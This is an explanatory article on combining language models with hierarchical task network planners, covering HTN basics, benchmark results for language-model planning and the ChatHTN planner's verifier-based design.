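# Combining language models with hierarchical task network planners

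## What is hierarchical task network planning, and what is a language model asked to add?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out a sequence of actions before anyone carries them out. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning is one of its older techniques. A user gives the program a large task, such as delivering a package, and a library of recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The program applies the recipes until every remaining step can be carried out directly. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the idea to a 1975 planner called NOAH. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) lists later uses, including production lines, spacecraft, evacuations and the card game bridge.

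Large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, entered this field around 2023. They produce plausible plans for almost any everyday task, but without any guarantee that the plans work. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025) note in *ChatHTN* that a model can even produce a plan for a problem that has no solution, such as one where a key resource is missing. An HTN planner checks every step, but it fails when its library has no recipe for the task. Researchers who combine the two hope to keep the planner's checking and get the missing knowledge from the model.

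### States, tasks and methods

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use the example of a package, *pck*, that has to get from an address *src* in one city to an address *dest* in another. Trucks move only within a city, and planes fly only between airports, so the package travels by truck, then plane, then truck.

In the planner's model of this world, a **state** is the set of facts that hold at one moment. One such state contains at(pck, src), at(truck1, src), at(plane1, ap1) and at(truck2, ap2), along with fixed facts about which places are airports and which share a city. The planner treats any fact missing from the set as false.

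An **operator** defines a kind of action by its preconditions and effects. The operator loadTruck(t, p, l) requires truck t and package p to be at the same location l. Its effect is that p is in t and no longer at l. With real names in place of the letters it becomes an **action**, such as loadTruck(truck1, pck, src). If the state s satisfies the preconditions of action a, the next state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

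where del(a) holds the facts that the action makes false, here at(pck, src), and add(a) those that it makes true, here at(pck, truck1).

All of this HTN planning shares with ordinary ("classical") planning. What it adds is a second kind of task. A **primitive task** corresponds to one action. A **compound task**, such as truckTransport(p, s, d), "take package p by truck from s to d", has no action of its own, and the planner must break it into subtasks first. A **method** is a recipe for doing so. It names the compound task, the conditions under which the recipe applies, and the subtasks that replace the task:

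```
method truckTransportM
  task:        truckTransport(p, s, d)
  conditions:  at(p, s), at(t, s), sameCity(s, d)
  subtasks:    loadTruck(t, p, s), drive(t, s, d), unloadTruck(t, p, d)
```

Most planners want this in a formal language. PDDL is the standard one for planning without hierarchies, and Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, extended it with tasks and methods. In HDDL the same recipe reads:

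```
(:method truckTransportM
  :parameters (?p - package ?s ?d - location ?t - truck)
  :task (truckTransport ?p ?s ?d)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?s) (at ?t ?s) (sameCity ?s ?d))
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (loadTruck ?t ?p ?s)
    (drive ?t ?s ?d)
    (unloadTruck ?t ?p ?d)))
```

Variables start with a question mark, and the word after the dash is the variable's type. The task doesn't include a truck, so the planner picks one, but ?t still appears among the parameters because HDDL requires a method to declare every variable it uses.

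The keyword `:ordered-subtasks` fixes the sequence of subtasks. An author can instead write `:subtasks` and specify only part of the order, which lets the planner interleave the steps of two deliveries. When every method fixes its sequence, the problem belongs to **total-order HTN planning**, the simpler and more common setting in competitions. Höller and colleagues point out that planners usually implement a method's precondition as an extra step somewhere before the subtasks. In a partial order, other steps can come between that step and the subtasks, so the condition may no longer hold when the subtasks begin.

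**Decomposition** means replacing a compound task with the subtasks of one of its methods. The word also refers to the tree that results from doing this repeatedly. A planning problem consists of an initial state, an initial task network (a set of tasks with their ordering), and a **domain model**, which contains the operators, tasks and methods. A **plan** solves the problem if its actions result from repeatedly decomposing the initial tasks and each action's preconditions hold when it is executed.

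### A planner at work

The best-known procedure for finding such a plan comes from SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner of 1999. SHOP tracks the current state, a list of remaining tasks and the plan so far, and it always processes the first task on the list.

- If the list is empty, it returns the plan.
- If the first task is primitive and its action is applicable, it updates the state, appends the action to the plan and moves on. If the action is not applicable, this line of search fails.
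- If the first task is compound, it picks a method whose conditions hold and puts the method's subtasks at the front of the list. Should that choice fail later, it comes back and tries the next one. When no choices remain, this line of search fails too.

SHOP plans steps in the order they will be executed, so the full state is available at every point and checking preconditions takes little computation.

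Now suppose that the first city has two airports, ap0 and ap1, and that the only plane stands at ap1. The method for transportPackage accepts any airport in the right city, and the one method for planeTransport requires a plane already standing at the departure airport. If the planner happens to try ap0 first, the search runs like this:

| First task on the list | What the planner does | Package is at |
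|---|---|---|
| transportPackage(pck, src, dest) | Picks ap0 for departure; lists a truck leg, a plane leg and a truck leg | src |
| truckTransport(pck, src, ap0) | Applies truckTransportM: load, drive, unload truck1 | ap0 |
| planeTransport(pck, ap0, ap2) | Finds no plane at ap0, hence no applicable method | ap0 |
| transportPackage(pck, src, dest), again | Drops the three actions, restores the old state, picks ap1 | src |
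| truckTransport(pck, src, ap1) | Load, drive, unload truck1 | ap1 |
| planeTransport(pck, ap1, ap2) | Load, fly, unload plane1 | ap2 |
| truckTransport(pck, ap2, dest) | Load, drive, unload truck2 | dest |

The fourth row shows **backtracking**. It is harmless here because nothing has moved yet, but it would not be if a real truck had already driven the package to the wrong airport. The final plan has nine actions, three for each leg.

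If the planner had tried ap1 first, it would have found a plan without backtracking. The order of choices hardly matters on a problem this small, but on a large one it can determine whether the search finishes. SHOP2, the successor to SHOP, therefore lets the author of a domain model sort the alternatives, for example by expected cost, so that the planner tries the most promising first.

### A task to perform, a goal to reach

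A classical planner receives a goal, which describes the state it should bring about, such as at(pck, dest), and any sequence of actions that reaches that state is a valid plan. An HTN planner is instead given a task to perform, so Höller and colleagues made the goal optional in HDDL, and a typical problem file just lists tasks.

If the package is already at its destination, a classical planner returns an empty plan. An HTN planner can do so only if someone has written a method with no subtasks for that case. Both the HDDL paper and Georgievski and Aiello's overview include such methods. An HTN planner is also restricted to the actions its methods use. If the model contains an operator for sending a package by bicycle courier but no method uses it, no plan will include a courier, even when one would be convenient. Because of this restriction, the method library could serve to limit what an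 automated agent may do.

In the standard definition, a compound task is only a name, without effects, so finishing it need not achieve anything. Suppose truckTransportM were missing its last subtask, unloadTruck. On a journey between two cities, the error would show up at the airport, because loading the plane requires the package to be at the airport and it is still in the truck. For a delivery within one city, no later step depends on the package, so the planner returns "load, drive" and counts the task as done with the package still in the truck.

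One remedy is to also write an explicit goal into the problem. Another is to use **annotated tasks**, which are compound tasks with their own preconditions and intended effects. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues annotate truckTransport with the effect at(p, d), so their program can test for that effect once the subtasks are complete.

### What the planner guarantees

Planning researchers want a planner to be **sound**, meaning that every plan it returns is correct relative to the stated model, and **complete**, meaning that it returns a plan whenever one exists.

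What soundness guarantees depends on what the planning model contains. The plan "load, drive" from the faulty method above is correct if the model has no annotations or goal, because it follows the library and each action can be executed, but it is incorrect once the annotation is added. In either case, the guarantee is only relative to the model, which may be wrong about the world or about what its user wanted. For the 2000 planning competition, SHOP's team wrote the domain descriptions by hand and made mistakes in two of them. The search algorithm worked correctly, but SHOP produced wrong solutions in those two domains and the judges disqualified it from them. Nau and colleagues later wrote a translator that turns PDDL operators into SHOP2's notation. This gave a correct starting point, but a person still had to add the problem-solving knowledge.

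Nau and colleagues call the SHOP2 procedure sound and complete over a large class of problems, while Muñoz-Avila and colleagues state that planners such as SHOP are not complete. The disagreement seems to come from the difference between an abstract procedure and a running program. The abstract procedure "nondeterministically" chooses a method, as though it could always guess well. A program has to try the options in some order, and depth-first search can follow a bad option forever. For example, one method in the HDDL paper gets to a location by first getting to some intermediate location and then driving the last stretch. Because the first subtask is again "get to", a planner that always tries this method first can keep expanding it without ever producing a drive action.

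Completeness is also relative to the method library. Without a method for planeTransport, SHOP reports failure, even though it has operators for loading, flying and unloading a plane, and those three actions would deliver the package. SHOP is still complete in the formal sense, because its methods cannot generate a solution.

### Why the methods are the bottleneck

The planner therefore needs a method for every compound task in every situation where the task could be done, and people have traditionally written these methods by hand. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) note that domain experts have to supply the tasks and methods, that the resulting models are harder to validate, debug and maintain than classical ones, and that few tools exist to help. Georgievski and Aiello found no agreed way to quantify the effort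 and called the available answers anecdotal, partly because so much depends on the author's experience. However, Nau and colleagues found it fairly easy to write one logistics domain in HTN form, while expressing the same domain in PDDL took several months. The benefit of good methods is clear. SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems in the 2002 competition, more than any other entrant, after its team had put what they described as a great deal of effort into crafting its methods. Language models are attractive here because methods mostly describe ordinary procedures. Nau and colleagues compare them to "standard operating procedures", and language models train on text that contains a great many of those.

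### The jobs a language model can take

Researchers have asked models to do more than write methods. *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible uses along two dimensions, the first of which is the model's role in the planning process. A model can help define the problem, either by translating information that is already explicit or by generating what is missing. It can help work out the plan, as the sole planner, as a component inside a search algorithm or as an outside adviser. Or it can process a finished plan, by explaining it to a person or converting it into a form a robot can run.

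The second dimension is how the designer gets better answers out of the model in whichever role it has. One way is to supply more knowledge, through further training, examples in the prompt or feedback on earlier attempts. The other is to make more calls, which may split the problem into pieces, refine one answer step by step or combine several independent answers. This choice changes how often the model is right. It leaves open what happens when the model is wrong, and for that the role matters more. The roles reduce, for practical purposes, to six jobs:

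| Job | What the model supplies | What the symbolic part still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | The whole plan, perhaps with its decomposition | Nothing during planning; a separate checker can reject the result |
| Fill a gap | Subtasks for one compound task that has no usable method | All other decompositions, every action's preconditions, backtracking |
| Write the library | Methods, sometimes operators too | The search, and a check against the model just written |
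| Translate the instruction | The initial tasks, sometimes the initial state | Methods, operators and search |
| Guide the search | A score or preference among options | Which options are legal, and whether a plan is valid |
| Carry out the steps | The means of performing each step | Which steps, in what order |

Using a language model to guide the search carries the least risk. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had models write only a function that estimates how much work remains. Their planner never discards an option because of that estimate, even if it is infinite. A poor function slows the search, but it cannot make an invalid plan valid or permanently prevent the planner from finding a valid one.

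A language model that fills gaps can do more damage, though the planner catches much of it. If the model proposes flying the package out of an airport that has no plane, the precondition of the first action fails and the planner rejects the proposal. But a proposal passes this check if its actions can all be executed, even if they leave the package in the wrong place. This is why Muñoz-Avila and colleagues pair gap-filling with annotated tasks.

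When the model translates an instruction for the planner, the risk is an error before planning begins. "Get this to my sister" doesn't give an address, so the model has to infer one. If it infers the wrong one, the planner will produce a valid plan for delivering the package to the wrong place. In the *Roadmap*'s terms, this inference is closer to generation than translation, and everyday instructions often require it.

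When a language model writes the planning library, the consequences of its mistakes depend on whether it also writes the operators. If the operators are trusted, bad methods lead to failure, wasted search, or a plan that can be executed but doesn't accomplish the intended task. If the model also writes the operators, calling a plan executable means only that its steps are consistent with the model's own description of the world.

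The last job reverses the usual arrangement by putting the planner above the language model. In *Towards a General Framework*, Puerta-Merino and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Hsiao and colleagues in which a symbolic HTN planner does the high-level reasoning and a language-model agent plans the low-level details. In such a system, the hierarchy requires the truck to be loaded before it drives, but it doesn't constrain how the agent loads it unless something monitors each step.

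A designer can combine these jobs, and a single program can switch between them as it runs. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025) start with a planner that calls ChatGPT to fill a gap. They then turn the answer into a general method and add it to the library, so planning for the next package on a similar route may not require calling the model.

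## How well do language models produce hierarchical plans on their own?

The simplest way to plan with a language model is to give it the problem and ask for a plan. Puerta-Merino and colleagues did this with HTN problems for their *Roadmap* in January 2025. On more than 500 problems, the model produced 25 correct plans and no correct decompositions. Language models have since become far better at planning without hierarchies, but nobody appears to have published results from repeating the hierarchical test with a newer model.

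### The hierarchical baseline

The team used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, an open model they described as one of the best available. The problems came from the total-order HTN track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. The model had to plan without any of the aids in the *Roadmap*'s taxonomy, such as worked examples, feedback or repeated calls. The team tested the model on 15 domains before they ran out of time and computing power.

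An answer to an HTN problem has two parts, a plan and the decomposition that produced it. For one truck leg of the package delivery, a simplified answer looks like this:

```
1  loadTruck truck1 pck src
2  drive truck1 src ap1
3  unloadTruck truck1 pck ap1
4  truckTransport pck src ap1  ->  truckTransportM  1 2 3
```

The first three lines are the plan. The fourth records that the method truckTransportM replaced the compound task with steps 1 to 3. The competition's official verifier scored each answer on four measures:

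- **Plan feasibility:** the plan is syntactically correct, so the verifier can read it.
- **Plan correctness:** the actions can be executed in order and reach a goal state.
- **Decomposition feasibility:** the decomposition is syntactically correct.
- **Decomposition correctness:** the decomposition matches the plan.

If line 4 listed steps 1, 2 and 5, the plan would still be correct, but the decomposition would not match it.

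A "correct plan" on this scale may not solve the HTN problem, because the second measure ignores whether the methods could have produced the plan. For example, a delivery by the bicycle courier would pass even though no method uses the courier.

For comparison, the team used the published scores of PandaDealer, which won the track's satisficing contest. In that contest, any valid plan counts, and lower-cost plans score higher. Each score is the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of PandaDealer's best plan, so a score of 1 means the two plans had equal cost.

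| Domain | Problems | PandaDealer score | Well-formed plans | Correct plans | Well-formed decompositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 30 | 0.89 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Barman | 20 | 0.78 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Blocks | 30 | 0.77 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Depots | 30 | 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Factories | 20 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Freecell | 60 | 0.13 | 38 | 18 | 0 |
| Hiking | 30 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamps | 30 | 0.48 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
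| Logistics | 80 | 0.98 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiarm | 74 | 0.95 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot | 20 | 0.92 | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Satellite | 20 | 0.92 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Towers | 20 | 0.65 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport | 40 | 0.73 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Woodwork | 30 | 0.69 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of the rows** | **534** | **11.29** | **190** | **25** | **16** |

The language model produced no correct decompositions in any domain. Its plans were well formed for 36% of the 534 problems and correct for 4.7%, and its decompositions were well formed for 3.0%. The 534 is the sum of the table's rows, but the paper prints a total of 614, which would make the shares 31%, 4% and 3%. PandaDealer's scores also don't add up to the printed total of 14.42, and their mean over the 15 rows is 0.75, compared with a printed 0.80. The language model's columns add up to their printed totals. These discrepancies don't change the overall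 result.

About two thirds of the plans failed because the verifier couldn't read their format, but well-formed plans often failed too. In Woodwork, 26 of 30 plans were well formed and none was correct. None of the 30 well-formed plans in Multiarm was correct either, though PandaDealer scored 0.95 there. In Logistics, PandaDealer's best domain at 0.98, the model produced one correct plan in 80 attempts.

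Freecell, a domain based on the card game, is an outlier. It supplied 18 of the model's 25 correct plans, and without it the model's rate falls to 7 in 474, or 1.5%. It was also PandaDealer's worst domain by far, with a score of 0.13. PandaDealer may have solved more than 13% of the problems, though, because inefficient plans earn only partial credit. It also had to follow the methods, whereas none of the model's 18 plans came with even a well-formed decomposition. So the model may have found more working action sequences in Freecell than PandaDealer did, but it solved no HTN problems there.

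The model also rarely produced a correct plan and a well-formed decomposition in the same answer. Only the Lamps, Logistics and Robot domains have at least one of each, and each has only one correct plan, so at most three answers can have had both. Puerta-Merino and colleagues attribute this to the model's architecture, which uses the same amount of computation however hard the problem is and so struggles to meet several demands at once. This explanation is plausible for a model that answers immediately, but less so for the **reasoning models** that have appeared since late 2024, which write out intermediate steps before answering and can write more of them for harder problems.

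### Planning without a hierarchy has improved

The baseline fitted a common view among planning researchers at the time, that language models are pattern matchers that write fluent text but can't work through a problem in which each step constrains the next. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that such models "can't plan" but can help if an external verifier checks their proposals. Measurements from the period supported this view. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 160 classical planning problems. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, returned a valid plan for 16.87% of them, while the conventional planner BFWS-FF solved 86.25%.

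*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against that view. Its revised version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, and many were far larger than the usual tests for language models. Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validation program checked the plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. In the results below, "renamed" means that the researchers replaced every name in the problem with a random string.

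| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 3 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 23 | 6 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 6 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 31 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 3 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
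| Transport | 33 | 33 | 2 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total of 360** | **204** | **234** | **20** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

Earlier studies of language models usually used the planner LAMA as their baseline. Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing track in 2023. GPT-3.5 solved no problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA. Some of the valid plans have hundreds of steps, and one by GPT-5 has 1,729.

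Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, the model solved about half as many problems as either planner. The planners also finish many problems within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors.

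Renaming tests whether a model relies on the meaning of words such as "truck". After renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems and GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini may have seen these domains in training. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight from their structure alone, for instance identifying Sokoban as a puzzle about pushing boxes. However, it solved only seven fewer problems in the four domains it never recognised, and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

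*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro's plans in Blocksworld, where blocks have to be restacked, are often close to the shortest possible. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini models often used a cruder approach in their reasoning, putting every block on the table and then building the target stacks from scratch. This also gives valid plans but can waste many moves.

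### Reliability is a separate matter

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan at all. A model's plan still needs checking, though, since the best model in the comparison failed on 115 of 360 problems. Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), who include Corrêa and Pereira, call language models poor planners and say that using them reliably requires coupling them with sound search. The results here are easier to reconcile with the need for search than with the description of language models as poor planners.

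In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how plans fail. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of which had no solution, and checked every action against a PDDL model hidden from the language models. They ran four language models, including the small and by then old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, with six prompting strategies and three designs for agents that act step by step.

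The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when a model had to submit a complete plan. The best result fell to 40% when an agent acted through tools and any inapplicable action ended the attempt. Acting step by step should not have been harder, because an agent could have worked out the whole plan from the task description and then executed it within its budget of tool calls. Instead, the agents mostly acted without inspecting the current state, and most failed attempts ended in a violated precondition. SHOP's precondition checks would have rejected these inapplicable actions during planning.

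The models were even worse at recognising unsolvable tasks, which they did in under 10% of attempts. In an earlier study that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview recognised unsolvable Blocksworld tasks 27% of the time. Elaborate prompting didn't clearly improve planning, although the heavier strategies used 5 to 22 times as many tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes) as a direct prompt.

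The effect of wording seems to depend heavily on the model. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the predicates in Blocksworld problems without changing the problems' structure. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, and the model never declined to answer. Every problem could be solved in 12 steps or fewer, so a model that failed a third of them under the original names is probably much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

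Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a reason why progress might be uneven. They gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions covering eight planning skills, and fitted statistical models of ability to the answers. The best fit had two separate abilities, with the chance of a correct answer modelled as

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

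Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns the difference between each ability and its matching difficulty into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. The first ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is applicable and what state results. The second covers the whole problem, such as whether a state can be reached and which facts must become true in every possible plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely improved the second. The study did not include the largest commercial models, so its results don't show whether they have the same weakness.

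If they do, it would matter for HTN planning, because checking that a truck is at the right address before loading it uses the first ability, while choosing the airport that has a plane before sending the truck there uses the second.

### Decompositions remain untested

Corrêa and colleagues gave their models flat PDDL problems, which have no compound tasks or methods. Meneguzzi and colleagues gave HTN domains to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but had them write search heuristics while a planner did the decomposition. The January 2025 result of zero is therefore still the available figure for correct decompositions, and it was measured on a model from 2024.

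A reasoning model would very likely do better today. Two thirds of the baseline's plans failed because of format errors, and a model that can write hundreds of valid steps in PDDL can probably get the format right. The methods might even help, because they describe how to do each task.

It is harder to guess how much a hierarchy would help, because it also restricts the model's choices. In Blocksworld, a language model can move every block to the table and start again, and any plan that reaches the goal counts. In an HTN problem, it must follow the recipes it is given and record accurately which recipe produced each step. Writing hierarchical planning models, a different task, also seems harder than writing flat ones. In a later experiment by Puerta-Merino and colleagues, 1% of the generated hierarchical models were syntactically valid, compared with 20% of the flat ones.

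The same gap in time affects most published hybrids. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built ChatHTN on ChatGPT, and other experiments used GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. These models predate GPT-5 and the jump in unaided planning that came with it. A newer model might well supply better methods and improve a hybrid's results. It might also solve more of the test problems alone, which would shrink the hybrid's advantage. The old experiments don't show which effect is larger. Those that used Gemini 2.0 Flash can no longer be rerun as they were, because Google has withdrawn the model from its API.

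## Can a language model supply a missing method while the planner is running?

When an HTN planner reaches a task for which it has no usable method, it abandons that line of search, even if the missing steps would be obvious to a person. ChatHTN, a planner that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues presented in May 2025, asks ChatGPT for the steps instead. It adds them to its task list, tests whether they achieve the task, and returns to ordinary planning. A wrong answer can make ChatHTN fail, but ChatHTN won't accept a task as done unless the task's stated effects hold. How often the planner succeeds depends on how much of the job the missing method covers. In the published tests, GPT-4-turbo did worst when the missing method was the one for the whole job.

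### The algorithm

Nau (2013), in *Pyhop, version 1.2.2*, wrote a short planner in Python that works much like SHOP. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues added the queries and the tests to it. In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
seek(state, tasks, plan):
 1  if tasks is empty: return plan
 2  let t be the first task and rest the others
 3  if t is primitive:
 4      if its action is not applicable in state: return failure
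 5      return seek(state after the action, rest, plan + action)
 6  for each method that applies to t in state:
 7      result = seek(state, its subtasks + verifier(t) + rest, plan)
 8      if result is not failure: return result
 9  answer = ChatGPT's list of primitive tasks for t
10  return seek(state, answer + verifier(t) + rest, plan)
```

Lines 1 to 5 are ordinary SHOP. For a compound task t, ChatHTN first tries the methods in the library (lines 6 to 8). Unlike SHOP, it places a **verifier task**, verifier(t), directly after the subtasks. This is an action with no effects whose preconditions are the intended effects of t. The planner reaches it only after dealing with all the subtasks. If the intended effects don't hold at that point, the planner returns failure at line 4, as it would for any other inapplicable action.

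ChatHTN queries the language model only when the library has no methods left to try. This saves a lot of time because, according to Xu and Muñoz-Avila, a query takes several seconds, while decomposing a task with a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

ChatHTN can query the language model even when a method applies. The call in line 7 includes the rest of the task list, so it also fails when a later task fails. ChatHTN can then query the model about a task that the library had handled.

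ChatHTN can also query ChatGPT because a method selected a poor option. In Pyhop, a method is a Python function that returns a single list of subtasks. When SHOP chose airport ap0, which had no plane, it recovered by trying ap1. Pyhop can't try ap1 after a method picks ap0 unless the method's author wrote a second method for that purpose. ChatHTN would query ChatGPT for a way to get the package from ap0 to ap2 by plane, and a good answer would begin by flying the plane over from ap1. The resulting plan would work but include one more flight than necessary.

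In the published pseudocode, the line numbered 1 here mistakenly returns an empty plan instead of the plan built so far. The other lines pass a successful result upwards unchanged, so every successful search would end with an empty plan. Pyhop's code returns the accumulated plan, which is clearly what Muñoz-Avila and colleagues meant. Taken literally, line 5 also appends each verifier to the plan, because a verifier is a primitive task. That would be harmless, and the sample plan that Xu and Muñoz-Avila print contains no verifiers.

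Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that steps from ChatGPT could send the planner into an infinite loop. An answer contains only primitive tasks, so it can't loop by itself, but presumably its steps can restore an earlier state in which a recursive method starts over. ChatHTN's implementation therefore includes a check that the pseudocode omits. It records each pair of state and task visited and reports failure if a pair comes up again. As described, this rule would also reject some harmless repetitions, such as a task list that contains the same delivery twice when that delivery has already been made.

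### Telling ChatGPT what the task means

Without methods, planeTransport is only a name, so ChatHTN needs annotated tasks, which Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter (2008), in *HTN-MAKER*, introduced for a program that learns methods from example plans. The annotation for the plane leg is short:

```
task:           planeTransport(p, s, d)
preconditions:  at(p, s), airport(s), airport(d)
effects:        at(p, d)
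```

Someone has to write an annotation for every compound task. This is less work than writing methods, because the annotation specifies only where the package must end up, not how it gets there.

Each query has two prompts. The first contains the annotation, the current state, all operators (as Python functions) and helper functions for conditions such as sameCity. It also includes a request for a step-by-step breakdown of the task and an instruction not to invent operators. The second prompt repeats this material and adds the model's first answer, with a request for the same steps as a bare list of operator names and arguments, one per line. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues got better results from two prompts than from a single prompt containing all the instructions. If the model still invents an operator, that attempt fails because Pyhop reports failure for any task name it doesn't recognise.

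The prompts leave out the method library and the remaining tasks. The language model's answer can therefore achieve the current task in a way that obstructs the next one, for instance by moving a truck that the next task needs. The prompts include the annotated preconditions, but the published algorithm never checks them, so ChatHTN can query the language model about a task that was impossible from the start.

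### One missing task, two answers

Suppose ChatHTN has planned the first truck leg of the delivery. The package and plane1 are at ap1, and the library has no method for planeTransport(pck, ap1, ap2). A good answer from ChatGPT would be to load the package onto plane1, fly the plane to ap2 and unload the package. A bad answer would have the same three steps, but with ap0, the other airport in the departure city, as the destination. Planes can fly between any two airports, so every action in the bad answer is applicable.

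| Next on the task list | With the good answer | With the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Load plane1 at ap1 | Package is in plane1 | Package is in plane1 |
| Fly plane1 | Plane is at ap2 | Plane is at ap0 |
| Unload plane1 | Package is at ap2 | Package is at ap0 |
| Verifier for planeTransport: at(pck, ap2) | Holds | Does not hold; failure |
| truckTransport(pck, ap2, dest) | Library method: load, drive, unload truck2 | Not reached |
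| Verifier for truckTransport: at(pck, dest) | Holds | Not reached |
| Verifier for transportPackage: at(pck, dest) | Holds; the list is empty | Not reached |

Even without the verifier, the planner would have found the mistake in this delivery, because truck2 can't collect a package from ap2 if the package isn't there. But ChatHTN would first have sent ChatGPT another query, about a truck leg starting from the wrong airport. If the user had asked only for the plane leg, only the verifier would have caught the error.

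After the failure, ChatHTN keeps searching. If the library has only one method each for transportPackage and truckTransport, ChatHTN backtracks to the first truck leg, finds no second method for it, and queries ChatGPT for a way to drive the package to the airport. If ChatGPT returns the three obvious actions, ChatHTN reaches planeTransport again and may send a second query about the flight. ChatGPT's answers vary, so this one might be right. If it is also wrong, ChatHTN backtracks to the top-level task and requests a plan for the entire delivery.

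One missing method can thus lead to four queries, or eight prompts. The number falls to three queries if the record of visited pairs carries over from one branch of the search to another, because the planner would then not consider the flight a second time. The published description of the check doesn't specify whether the record carries over.

### Why ChatHTN is sound

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound using a definition of when a plan satisfies its tasks. A plan satisfies a single compound task t from state s if its actions can run in order from s and t's effects, eff(t), hold in the resulting state. A plan satisfies a list (t₀, t₁, …, tₙ) from s if it can be split into two consecutive parts, where the first satisfies t₀ from s and leads to some state s′, and the second satisfies (t₁, …, tₙ) from s′.

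The verifier for t is an action with

pre = eff(t), add = ∅, del = ∅,

so it leaves the state unchanged and is applicable exactly when eff(t) holds. ChatHTN returns a plan only once its task list is empty. A primitive task leaves the list only if its action is applicable, which makes the whole sequence executable. A compound task leaves the list when its subtasks and its verifier take its place, and the verifier then leaves only if eff(t) holds. The point where the verifier passes is the point where the definition divides the plan.

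This argument doesn't depend on the source of the subtasks. The guarantee would still hold with an unreliable model or a random list of actions, but the planner would find far fewer plans.

An older approach checks the method instead of the state. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) surveys rules for which methods an author may write for a compound task with preconditions and effects. The weakest rule requires each stated effect of the task to be an effect of some step in the method. This would reject a truckTransportM that lacks the unloading step. It would accept load, drive, unload and load again, because the unloading step puts the package at its destination, even though the last step removes it. A verifier rejects that sequence, but it checks only one run from one state, so passing it doesn't show that the same steps work from other states.

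### Generated steps can break hand-written methods

Verifiers come from the earlier work on learning methods. Methods learned from a single example plan always gave correct results, but methods learned from several examples interacted in unexpected ways and sometimes produced plans that didn't achieve the task. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that, to their surprise, the same thing happened with ChatGPT's steps, even in plans built mostly from their own methods, which need no verifiers as long as the planner never queries ChatGPT. They therefore placed a verifier after every decomposition, including those from the hand-written library.

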